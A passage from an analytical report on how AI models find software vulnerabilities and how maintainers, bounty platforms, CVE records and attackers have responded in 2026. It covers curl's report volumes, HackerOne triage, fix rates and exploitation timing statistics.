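| DeepSeek V4 Pro, later version | 64 | 24% | 5.5% |

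The most precise combination missed at least three-quarters of the known flaws, partly because it filtered its own findings too strictly. The DeepSeek model kept only 77% of its real findings, which included ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and discarded the rest as false. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% and was almost as precise, so high precision does not always require discarding many real findings.

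Repeating a search helps, since an average run found only 68–91% of what the same model found in two runs. But repeating it with one model can make the search look more complete than it is. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, which by the same method implies a total of about 178. The other models had already shown that there were at least 265. The estimate is too low because a model tends to find and miss the same kinds of flaw each time. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were found by only one model, so using several models uncovers flaws that more runs of one model might not.

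The combined final results of all 48 runs left out 65 findings that the study confirmed, counting both security flaws and ordinary bugs. In 27 of these cases, a model had made the finding but wrongly discarded it when reviewing its own work.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried four models on 21 files from CyberGym, each containing a known flaw. With the standard harness, Composer-2.5 found 17 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found 8 and the small Gemma model found 4. This was easier than searching a whole project, because the models already had the right file. Google uses AI to search Chrome's code but still runs its other testing tools and accepts reports from outside researchers, according to SecurityWeek.

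## How maintainers and bug-bounty programmes have coped with the reports

An agent's finding improves security only after a maintainer has read the report, assessed it and released a fix. This work is best documented for curl, a free data-transfer program, because its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the reports the project receives.

### From bad reports to good ones

Only about 5% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, according to Lbath and colleagues. Many were well written but made up by language models, and maintainers called these "slop". In August Stenberg gave a keynote about them in Bonn, *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (2025).

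The curl project paid for valid reports through HackerOne from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Stenberg's blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) called the decision to stop "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Submitting an invalid report is free, so someone with a language model can profit by sending many careless reports and being paid for any that prove valid. The project also moved its reports to GitHub, regretted it, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

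The reports soon improved. By 22 April 2026, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos*, 15–16% of them described a real vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024, and many others pointed to an ordinary bug. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

Better models probably account for much of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to the end of the bounty. More advanced models came out in February, and reports then more than doubled across the industry, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an account by HackerOne's head of operations. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change as curl, and it is unlikely that all of those projects had just cancelled a bounty.

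The confirmed share of 15% leaves out reports of ordinary bugs, which can make a large difference. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes what happened after the curl project enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source software for flaws. On 5 November 2026, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers judged 5 of them to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 11% of the findings were correct as vulnerability reports, but 91% identified something to fix. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the 11%.

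Stenberg wrote in October that invented reports ("slop") had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Many included a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be hard to produce. Stenberg's remaining complaints are that the reports run to hundreds of lines and that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

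Developers of the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of model-written reports, compared with the 5% figure at curl. Lbath and colleagues take the wolfSSL figure from an October 2026 post about the library's part in an Anthropic security initiative. The curl figure covers reports from anyone who chose to send one in 2025, when models were weaker and the bounty still attracted careless senders.

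Whether a finding counts as a vulnerability may also depend on the software. Anthropic's public ledger (2026) of flaws found by its models lists 13 CVE records for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and rates six of them high or critical. If an encryption library accepts a forged certificate, that is clearly a vulnerability. Many of the recent findings in curl, by contrast, depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, so whether they are vulnerabilities is a matter of judgement.

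### The cost of good reports

A maintainer can dismiss a false report with a short reply, but a correct one needs a fix and, if the flaw is a vulnerability, an advisory and a CVE record. Stenberg, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and that he was working longer hours than ever before.

In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By 17 November, the project had confirmed 81. The 14 October release alone fixed 22, and the team released it a few weeks early because one of them was so serious (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). That vulnerability was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023.

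The maintainers had already tried refusing reports for the whole of July 2026, except those from customers who pay for support. The CVE rules require issuers such as curl to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. One person emailed a report to Stenberg, who ignored it. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause. Several other projects also took a break.

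Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team recovered and returned to work it had neglected. But the flaws were still there, and finders could wait until August to report them. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he would have been surprised if they had.

In October the project tried a more lasting measure and began handling minor flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could share the work. The maintainers also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because a finder can appeal under the CVE rules, and another issuer would then publish the record anyway.

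### Bounty platforms

HackerOne faces the same problem on a far larger scale. It received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, of which roughly 12,000 were valid and 35,000 were invalid, according to figures quoted by The CyberSec Guru. In the third quarter, volume was 130% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the second quarter, according to Lee. Public programmes had the sharpest increases, especially those covering open-source code, because many people run similar tools on the same files and report the same flaws.

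Lee expects the volume to keep climbing. But *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), citing The Register, reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches prompted by AI had peaked.

HackerOne first asked programmes to review their scope and rewards, and changed its code of conduct to make researchers responsible for whatever their tools write. Between July and September it began to require proof of identity from anyone who submits to a programme that pays. Programmes that offer no reward remain open to everyone.

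The company also gave much of the sorting to AI agents that are part of Hai, the system at the centre of the dispute over training on researchers' reports. The agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports with nothing to fix, and now handle close to half of all submissions. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. The company also hired more analysts. In October it processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

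Lee reports that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler verdicts. HackerOne made this measurement itself, and it excludes the harder reports, which still go to people. The agents also have an easier task than the models that Zheng and colleagues tested on disclosed reports. In that test, only about a third of GPT-5's rejections were correct, largely because few of the reports were invalid. If three-quarters had been invalid, as at HackerOne in March, about nine in ten rejections would have been correct at the same error rates. A wrongly closed report could still leave a serious flaw unfixed.

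Payments have risen more slowly than submissions. HackerOne paid researchers 26% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to its chief executive, Kara Sprague, in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). Because reports more than doubled from February, the average payment per submission almost certainly fell. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less, because programmes have little reason to pay for what their own tools can find. In a HackerOne survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher rewards.

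Other programmes have changed what a report must contain. Google revised the rules of its open-source bounty in March 2026, and GitHub revised the rules of its programme in May. Lbath and colleagues list both as now requiring proof with each report, but found no measurement of the effect. Requiring proof should stop most invented reports, but it will do less to reduce the number of reports about minor but real flaws, since Stenberg observes that a model can now produce a demonstration from "a prompt or two".

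Stricter rules for finders do not give maintainers more time to write fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, as one of those reporting that flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them. They recommend that funders now give paying for reviews and patches priority over paying for more findings.

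### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix across nine sets of results. Projects sign up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, and receive its findings as part of their normal work. Other finders send reports to outside maintainers, either in bulk or as a limited selection.

| How reports arrive | Source | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
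| Owner's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected | Google Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Selected | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Selected | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after outside review | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
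| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58–94% of the selected reports and 5–26% of those that arrived in bulk. The low rate for bulk reports predates language models. Between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from Syzbot, which automatically reports crashes in the Linux kernel.

The table does not show that selecting reports more carefully would get more of them fixed. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their findings. Project Zero, for example, is a team of expert researchers who look for serious flaws in major products, so its reports would probably get attention however they arrived. The periods also differ, since OSS-Fuzz and syzbot counted fixes within 90 days, while Anthropic's figures include reports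 that maintainers had received only days before the count.

Even comparing Anthropic's two rows does not isolate the effect of outside review, because the reviewers give priority to severe flaws. In May, by contrast, the model rated as high or critical only 175 of the 1,129 findings that Anthropic had sent directly. Maintainers may have fixed the reviewed findings more often because those findings were more urgent. A fair test would send similar findings by different routes, which none of these programmes did.

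Owners who search their own code for flaws seem to fix them quickly. Companies using a commercial Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers had asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

### How long fixes take

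For reported flaws that get fixed, the time from report to fix has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, gives makers 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases from six weeks, too few to establish a trend.

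Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took only 16 to 26 days. These reports may contain better demonstrations or concern more urgent flaws, so AI did not necessarily make the fixing easier.

These medians can remain steady while a backlog grows, because they exclude unfixed reports. They also describe large companies with paid security staff better than they describe volunteer projects. No advisory in the Zero Day Initiative sample credits an AI system, so the sample shows whether other reports had to wait longer, but not how vendors handled reports from AI systems.

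### Two readings of Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger has become the most quoted evidence that fixes lag behind discovery. It lists each finding as a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw. The string reveals nothing at first, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic gave these totals:

- Its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws.
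- Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.
- Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review.
- Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports.
- They had patched 629 flaws.

Lbath and colleagues use the total of 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or 12%. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a much lower figure from a review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, or 4% fixed.

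VulnCheck's two numbers add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total, so the two readings differ only in how many of the reported flaws they count as fixed. This is probably because VulnCheck counted the labels on individual entries, while Lbath and colleagues used the summary at the top of the page. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the summary counts any patch that landed after the report was sent. The labels may take longer to change. In an earlier review, VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for not updating the ledger in its first three weeks.

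If so, 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers had fixed. It could be too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. But VulnCheck found several entries whose patch predated the report, so Anthropic's work had not prompted every fix in the ledger. Another company, AISLE, had already found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

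Neither percentage measures how many real flaws remain open. Some reports sent without review may be false, and the 94.2% that the reviewing firms confirmed include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The curl team's verdict on its 45 findings shows how differently a maintainer may judge such reports. In November, Anthropic removed many reported findings from its totals because they duplicated its own earlier ones.

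The delay begins before a report reaches a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings it put through review. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

### Patches written by models

Maintainers would have less to do if models could also write reliable fixes. By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. In Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches. Linux kernel maintainers accepted every patch from another agent, PortGPT, but those patches adapted existing fixes to older versions of the kernel, which is easier than writing new ones.

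The lowest failure rate comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, whose users later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes. The figure is OpenAI's own and mainly reflects patches that caused visible trouble. A patch that fixes only part of a flaw may break nothing, so users have no reason to withdraw it. Patches written by people are sometimes incomplete too.

Lbath and colleagues cite two less favourable findings. The software company 1Password concluded in a 2026 report that models' patches for complex new flaws often look like fixes but contain defects. On a benchmark, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities.

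At curl, a few of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but Stenberg reports that most fixes still took human effort. In the one finding that was completely wrong, the suggested change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. When curl announces a set of fixes, researchers quickly use AI to look for similar mistakes or anything the fixes missed.

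### More patches, and more that can go wrong

Large software makers can pay people to deal with the findings, and they now release far more fixes than before. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update in July 2026, then a record, according to Hendrix and Faler. In October it fixed more than 1,400, Krebs on Security reported. The security company Palo Alto Networks had already issued a release by May with over five times as many patches as usual.

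Every customer then has to install these updates. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Installing so many patches quickly is also risky, because a patch can disrupt other software that relied on the old behaviour.

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler, citing CNBC and The Wall Street Journal, write that this suggests the rush to patch is causing failures. The timing fits, but large systems fail for many other reasons, so the cluster alone does not show that patches caused the outages.

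More patches would cause more failures even if each one were as safe as before. At the Defense Factory's withdrawal rate of 0.53%, about seven fixes would be withdrawn in a month with 1,400. Customers can reduce this risk by testing updates before they install them, but their systems stay open to attack during testing.

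## What the public record shows about disclosures and attacks

The number of CVE records has risen along with the number of patches. Issuers published 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly count nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Forecasters underestimated the number of CVE records for 2026. Trend Micro (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 from FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. In September, CISA reported that experts expected 96,000 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, though another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

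### More flaws, more severe and older

The rise extends to every class of flaw and to about two-thirds of the largest issuers. But six issuers account for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year before. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than about 30% in a year. Third parties, such as researchers and bounty companies, published only 1.6 times as many records as a year before. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners of code have gained the most from language models so far. But the same pattern would appear if owners began to publish flaws they used to fix quietly.

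The share of records rated high or critical (a score of 7 or more out of 10) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in who issues records could by itself cause such a rise, because some issuers cover more sensitive software than others. To account for this, Lbath and colleagues recalculated the share using the 2025 mix of issuers. The adjusted share rose by about four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and then by eleven points to 57% in July to October 2026.

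Trend Micro reports that the share of records rated critical has roughly halved as the number of records has grown. This is consistent with the other result, because the 56% combines critical flaws with the much larger group rated high.

Google's threat researchers use a stricter standard, rating a flaw as high-risk only if attackers can exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, and without overcoming any major obstacle. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of these high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August, which was still only about 3% of August's total. Google therefore does not consider most flaws with a high severity score especially dangerous in practice.

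Google also found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Google rated 58% of the probable AI discoveries medium-risk, compared with 28% of the others. Lbath and colleagues found no such difference in severity, but they compared AI-credited flaws only with other flaws from the same issuers. Google's researchers think their result largely reflects people pointing the agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between levels of access, in which case both findings can be right.

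Severe flaws that were at least ten years old when disclosed were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The range covers several kinds of software with dated releases, including the Linux kernel, Windows and open-source packages. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in records, but old flaws' share of the total also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

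These old flaws bear on a dispute about whether the surge will end. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the network-equipment maker's security group, expect it to level off once AI has worked through existing code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). That forecast can be right only if flaws are scarce enough to run out. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date. But the number of discoveries would keep rising until the search neared its end, so a rising count can't show whether flaws will run out.

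### Who is finding the flaws

The records of January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or organisations that no earlier record had credited received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022, to 51% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that people without a track record can now find flaws. These figures are approximate because they count credited names, so one person who uses two names counts as two finders.

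Reports on GitHub also came from many people. The number of people reporting flaws there more than doubled, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, according to Cyber Daily (2026). Anthropic's much-publicised campaign is a small part of the rise. By 9 November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVE records to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total.

The share of the rise that comes from AI is harder to establish. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". But only 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 name an AI system as the finder. Even if nobody would have found those flaws without AI, they account for less than 5% of the 50,111 extra records.

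In each quarter, 2.4 to 2.8% of CVE records credit an AI system. This is a lower bound, because more than half of all records credit nobody. Among those that name a finder, AI systems account for about 6%. That figure may also miss some AI use, since the format has no standard label for AI and a person who used a model may take the credit alone. Google's researchers add that cloud providers often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE identifier, so some AI findings never become records.

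The share of records that name AI barely changed while the total nearly quadrupled. If AI caused most of the rise and finders kept naming it as often as before, that share should have grown through the year. Finders may mention AI less often now that its use is ordinary, or other causes may have contributed more than Bressers suggests.

Several factors could explain the rise in CVE records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists issuers clearing their backlogs, the growth of GitHub's advisories, and the increase in the amount of software. The CVE Program has also let more organisations issue identifiers, which raises the count even if nobody finds anything new. A single issuer can visibly change the count. In November 2026, more than 100 records appeared for one medical-records program, OpenEMR, and VulnCheck published many of them in two batches.

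None of these explains well why old, severe flaws in heavily studied code surfaced so much more often in the same year. Agents had shown they could find such flaws, and the owners of that code report using them. AI is therefore probably a large cause of the rise, but the records do not support an estimate of its share.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Attackers use only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. Microsoft's monthly updates averaged about 100 advisories before June 2026, according to Talos. Attackers had already exploited flaws described in three of the 975 advisories in the September update and one of the 1,415 in October's.

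Reports on this subject often give the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which can be misleading when the total is growing. If the share stays at 1.4% while the total rises from 50,000 flaws to 100,000, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400.

Google's figures come close to this pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These were about 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months and about 0.26% of the 48,150 that CVE.ICU counted for 2025. The share hardly changed, but the average number per month rose by two-thirds.

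The number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue has grown only slightly, and it has fallen relative to the number of CVE records published. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in that time. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% at its peak in late 2023.

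| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period | 127 in 12 months | 141 in 8 months | +67% |
| VulnCheck | first evidence of exploitation, flaws of any age | 884 in 12 months | 495 in 6 months | +12% |
| Talos | additions to CISA's KEV catalogue | – | – | +37% |

All three numbers grew more slowly than disclosures, which Talos found had risen 105% from a year earlier. They were already growing before the 2026 models arrived. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

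In November VulnCheck still put the share of flaws exploited at about 1.4%, according to Cornelißen, but it was probably repeating the share from the first half of the year. At that rate, 100,000 records would include about 1,400 exploited flaws, ten times Google's 141, and VulnCheck is unlikely to have counted that many. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's catalogue with CISA's and two others, had only 674 new listings by the end of August. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the catalogues would have had to add more flaws in eleven weeks than in the previous eight months.

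The measured gap between the two counts is smaller but still wide, at about 83 flaws a month for VulnCheck and 18 for Google. Part of the gap arises because VulnCheck includes older flaws, such as one from 2019 if the first evidence of an attack appears in 2026, whereas Google's 141 were all disclosed in the current year. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025, 47.7%, or about 420, had identifiers from that year. Counting only those reduces VulnCheck's 2025 total from seven times Google's to a little over three times.

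Most of the remaining difference probably comes from where each organisation looks. VulnCheck draws on 79 sources, and Patchstack, which specialises in the website software WordPress, was most often the first of them to report an attack. Flaws in systems for managing websites make up a third of VulnCheck's listings in the first half of 2026, and many of these flaws are in small WordPress add-ons. Google relies on its own investigations and on outside reports it considers reliable. In a review of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned that it may not know of every case. VulnCheck's count is therefore closer to everything attackers have tried, while Google's is closer to the attacks its investigators consider well established.

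In Google's data, exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, while all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to about 18. If the totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers think it "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on published patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. That would fit the controlled tests in which agents did far better once they had a description or a fix. But the counts don't show whether AI caused the increase, and people were exploiting published flaws long before they had models to help.

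Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws that AI systems find, though the evidence is thin. Garrity combined a list of Anthropic's disclosures with one from researchers at Berkeley and found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity compares the 1.3% with the 1.4% for all flaws, but the two percentages measure different things, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws and divides them by the number of new records. Attackers exploited about 200 of the roughly 35,000 flaws recorded in the first half of 2026, or 0.6%, within 31 days. They have mostly had longer than that to exploit the AI-found flaws, so it is unclear whether those are more or less likely to be exploited than other new flaws.

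### How quickly attackers exploit them

Estimates of how quickly attacks begin seem to contradict each other even more. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch. Lbath and colleagues find no noticeable change since 2022 in the time between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in the KEV catalogue.

| Source | Start | End | Figure used | Result |
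|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | patch | first observed attack | mean | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | listing in CISA's KEV catalogue, if within 90 days | median | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | first evidence of exploitation, at any age | median | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

A few very early attacks can pull the mean time from patch to first exploitation far below the median. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 50 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 4 and 8 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 2 days, and the patch came first in four of the five cases. A mean of −7 days therefore does not show that attackers typically beat the patch by a week. The mean can also fall if investigators get better at discovering old zero-day attacks.

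The measures also start and stop at different events. Mandiant counts an attack that began two months before anyone noticed as −60 days, but the KEV catalogue records only the date CISA listed the flaw. The 90-day limit gives each year's flaws the same time to be attacked, but it leaves out slower cases. VulnCheck's median is far longer because it has no such limit and includes flaws that attackers began exploiting only after years.

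Mandiant's figure is weak evidence about AI. Most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, had happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. The figure of −7 days is an estimate for 2025, so it predates the most capable models.

Another measure of speed is the share of exploited flaws that attackers had already used by the day the CVE record appeared. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports a share of 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, it fell back to 23.4%. In the KEV catalogue, it has stayed between 24% and 30% since 2022. VulnCheck's half-yearly counts of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication have been just as stable, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in 2026.

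One estimate for 2026 does show exploitation getting much faster. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24 in a year, according to Carrier Management (2026). VulnCheck's median has also fallen, by a third, but its count of early attacks has not risen. Public exploit code, however, appeared a little later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

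Exploit code has become a poor indicator, however, because much of it is worthless. VulnCheck's researchers review thousands of public exploits a year, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws. The most common reason for rejecting a submission is that it contains no exploit.

On balance, the 2026 data show no clear sign that attackers as a group have become faster, though individual cases can still be very fast. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began to exploit five flaws in OpenEMR within 24 hours of their CVE records, and made more than 1,000 attacks on decoy copies of the program over the next 23 days.

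### How slowly organisations install fixes

Attackers have less need to hurry if the systems they target stay unpatched for weeks. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, although defenders have most reason to fix these first. A company that has updated most of its machines may still not count as having fully remediated a flaw. Tenable (2026), a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, adds that organisations had many more such flaws to deal with than a year earlier.

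Automatic updates speed up patching, but it is still slower than a fast attack. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which patching half the machines took 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. CISA's newer guidance, *BOD 26-04*, calls for patching in as little as three days where the danger is greatest.

As a rough calculation, suppose machines are patched at a constant rate, with half of the remaining ones patched every 27 days. An attack on day 5 would find 88% of them still unpatched, and an attack on day 1 would find 97%, so the attacker gains little from being four days faster. If half the remaining machines were patched every three days, the figures would be 31% and 79%, and those four days would matter much more. Faster attacks therefore add more risk for organisations that rely on prompt patching than for those that patch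 slowly, which are exposed either way.

### A record under strain

The institutions behind these numbers are short of money and staff. In April 2025 the federal contract under which MITRE runs the CVE programme came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. Records continued to appear, so the counts have no gap. But CISA both sponsors the CVE list and decides what enters the KEV catalogue, so cuts there could weaken the evidence on both disclosures and attacks.

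The National Vulnerability Database already had a backlog before the surge began, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, according to Greig. In April, NIST decided to concentrate the database's work on exploited flaws and important software, which affects the comparison of severity because all the records from July to October 2026 fall under the new policy and all those from 2025 under the old one. If NIST now scores mainly the more serious flaws, some minor ones will have no score, and the share rated high or critical will look larger than it is. Lbath and colleagues limit this problem by using the issuer's score wherever there is one, but the result then depends on the judgement of issuers, who may rate flaws in their own products too low or too high.

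A change in reporting delays can also look like a change in attackers' behaviour. The KEV and VulnCheck measures both start from the date of the CVE record, which may come well after the flaw became public. Curl's record, for example, appeared a week after its advisory. Attackers will seem faster if overloaded issuers publish their records later, and slower if CISA takes longer to list a flaw.

The KEV catalogue also omits many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. None of the OpenEMR flaws was in the catalogue by early December, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight of them and the program holds the records of about 200 million patients. CISA may have good reasons to omit some of these flaws, since it requires reliable evidence and a clear remedy. But because the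 catalogue is so selective, its median could remain stable even if attacks on software that CISA seldom lists changed considerably.

### Two readings of the flat attack times

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosures have doubled while the timing of attacks has hardly changed, and conclude that the records do not yet show which is correct. Defenders may be handling more findings, and more severe ones, as quickly as before. Or attackers may not yet be using the new tools at scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogues do not record.

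The first reading has some support. Records have grown fastest where owners report flaws in their own software, and an owner can usually have a fix ready before publishing. Garrity argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that advanced models are for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Verizon's 26% is hard to reconcile with this view, at least for the last stage, installing fixes. If most organisations leave even the known exploited flaws partly open, quick installation can't be the main reason attacks haven't become faster.

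VulnCheck's count of early attacks fits the second reading better. In each half-year compared, attackers began exploiting about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, even though the number of new flaws grew greatly. This suggests that attackers are limited by the time and skill needed to exploit flaws, or by the number of victims they can handle, rather than by a shortage of flaws. Agents could remove part of that limit. Attackers have used agents in confirmed cases, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents.

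The data may also have been collected too early. Lbath and colleagues measured attack times for flaws published up to mid-July 2026, and Garrity's figures end in June. Both datasets end before August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Evidence of an attack often appears months after the flaw is disclosed, so the counts for 2026 will keep rising after the year ends.

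## Known attacks in which models found or exploited flaws

Mass exploitation predates language models that can find flaws. In May 2023 the criminal extortion group Clop exploited a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to exchange large files. Clop began stealing data on 27 May, four days before the program's maker, Progress Software, released a fix. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people. Many of the organisations were affected only because a supplier that held their data used MOVEit. Language models almost certainly played no part. Investigators at the consultancy Kroll found signs that Clop was already testing the flaw in 2021, when no model could do such work.

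The attack depended on more than the flaw. Many organisations ran MOVEit, and anyone could reach it over the internet because its purpose was to exchange files with outsiders. Most copies were vulnerable at the same time because no fix existed yet. Slow patching gives attackers much the same opportunity with an n-day. Clop could also profit from the attack by threatening to publish what it had stolen.

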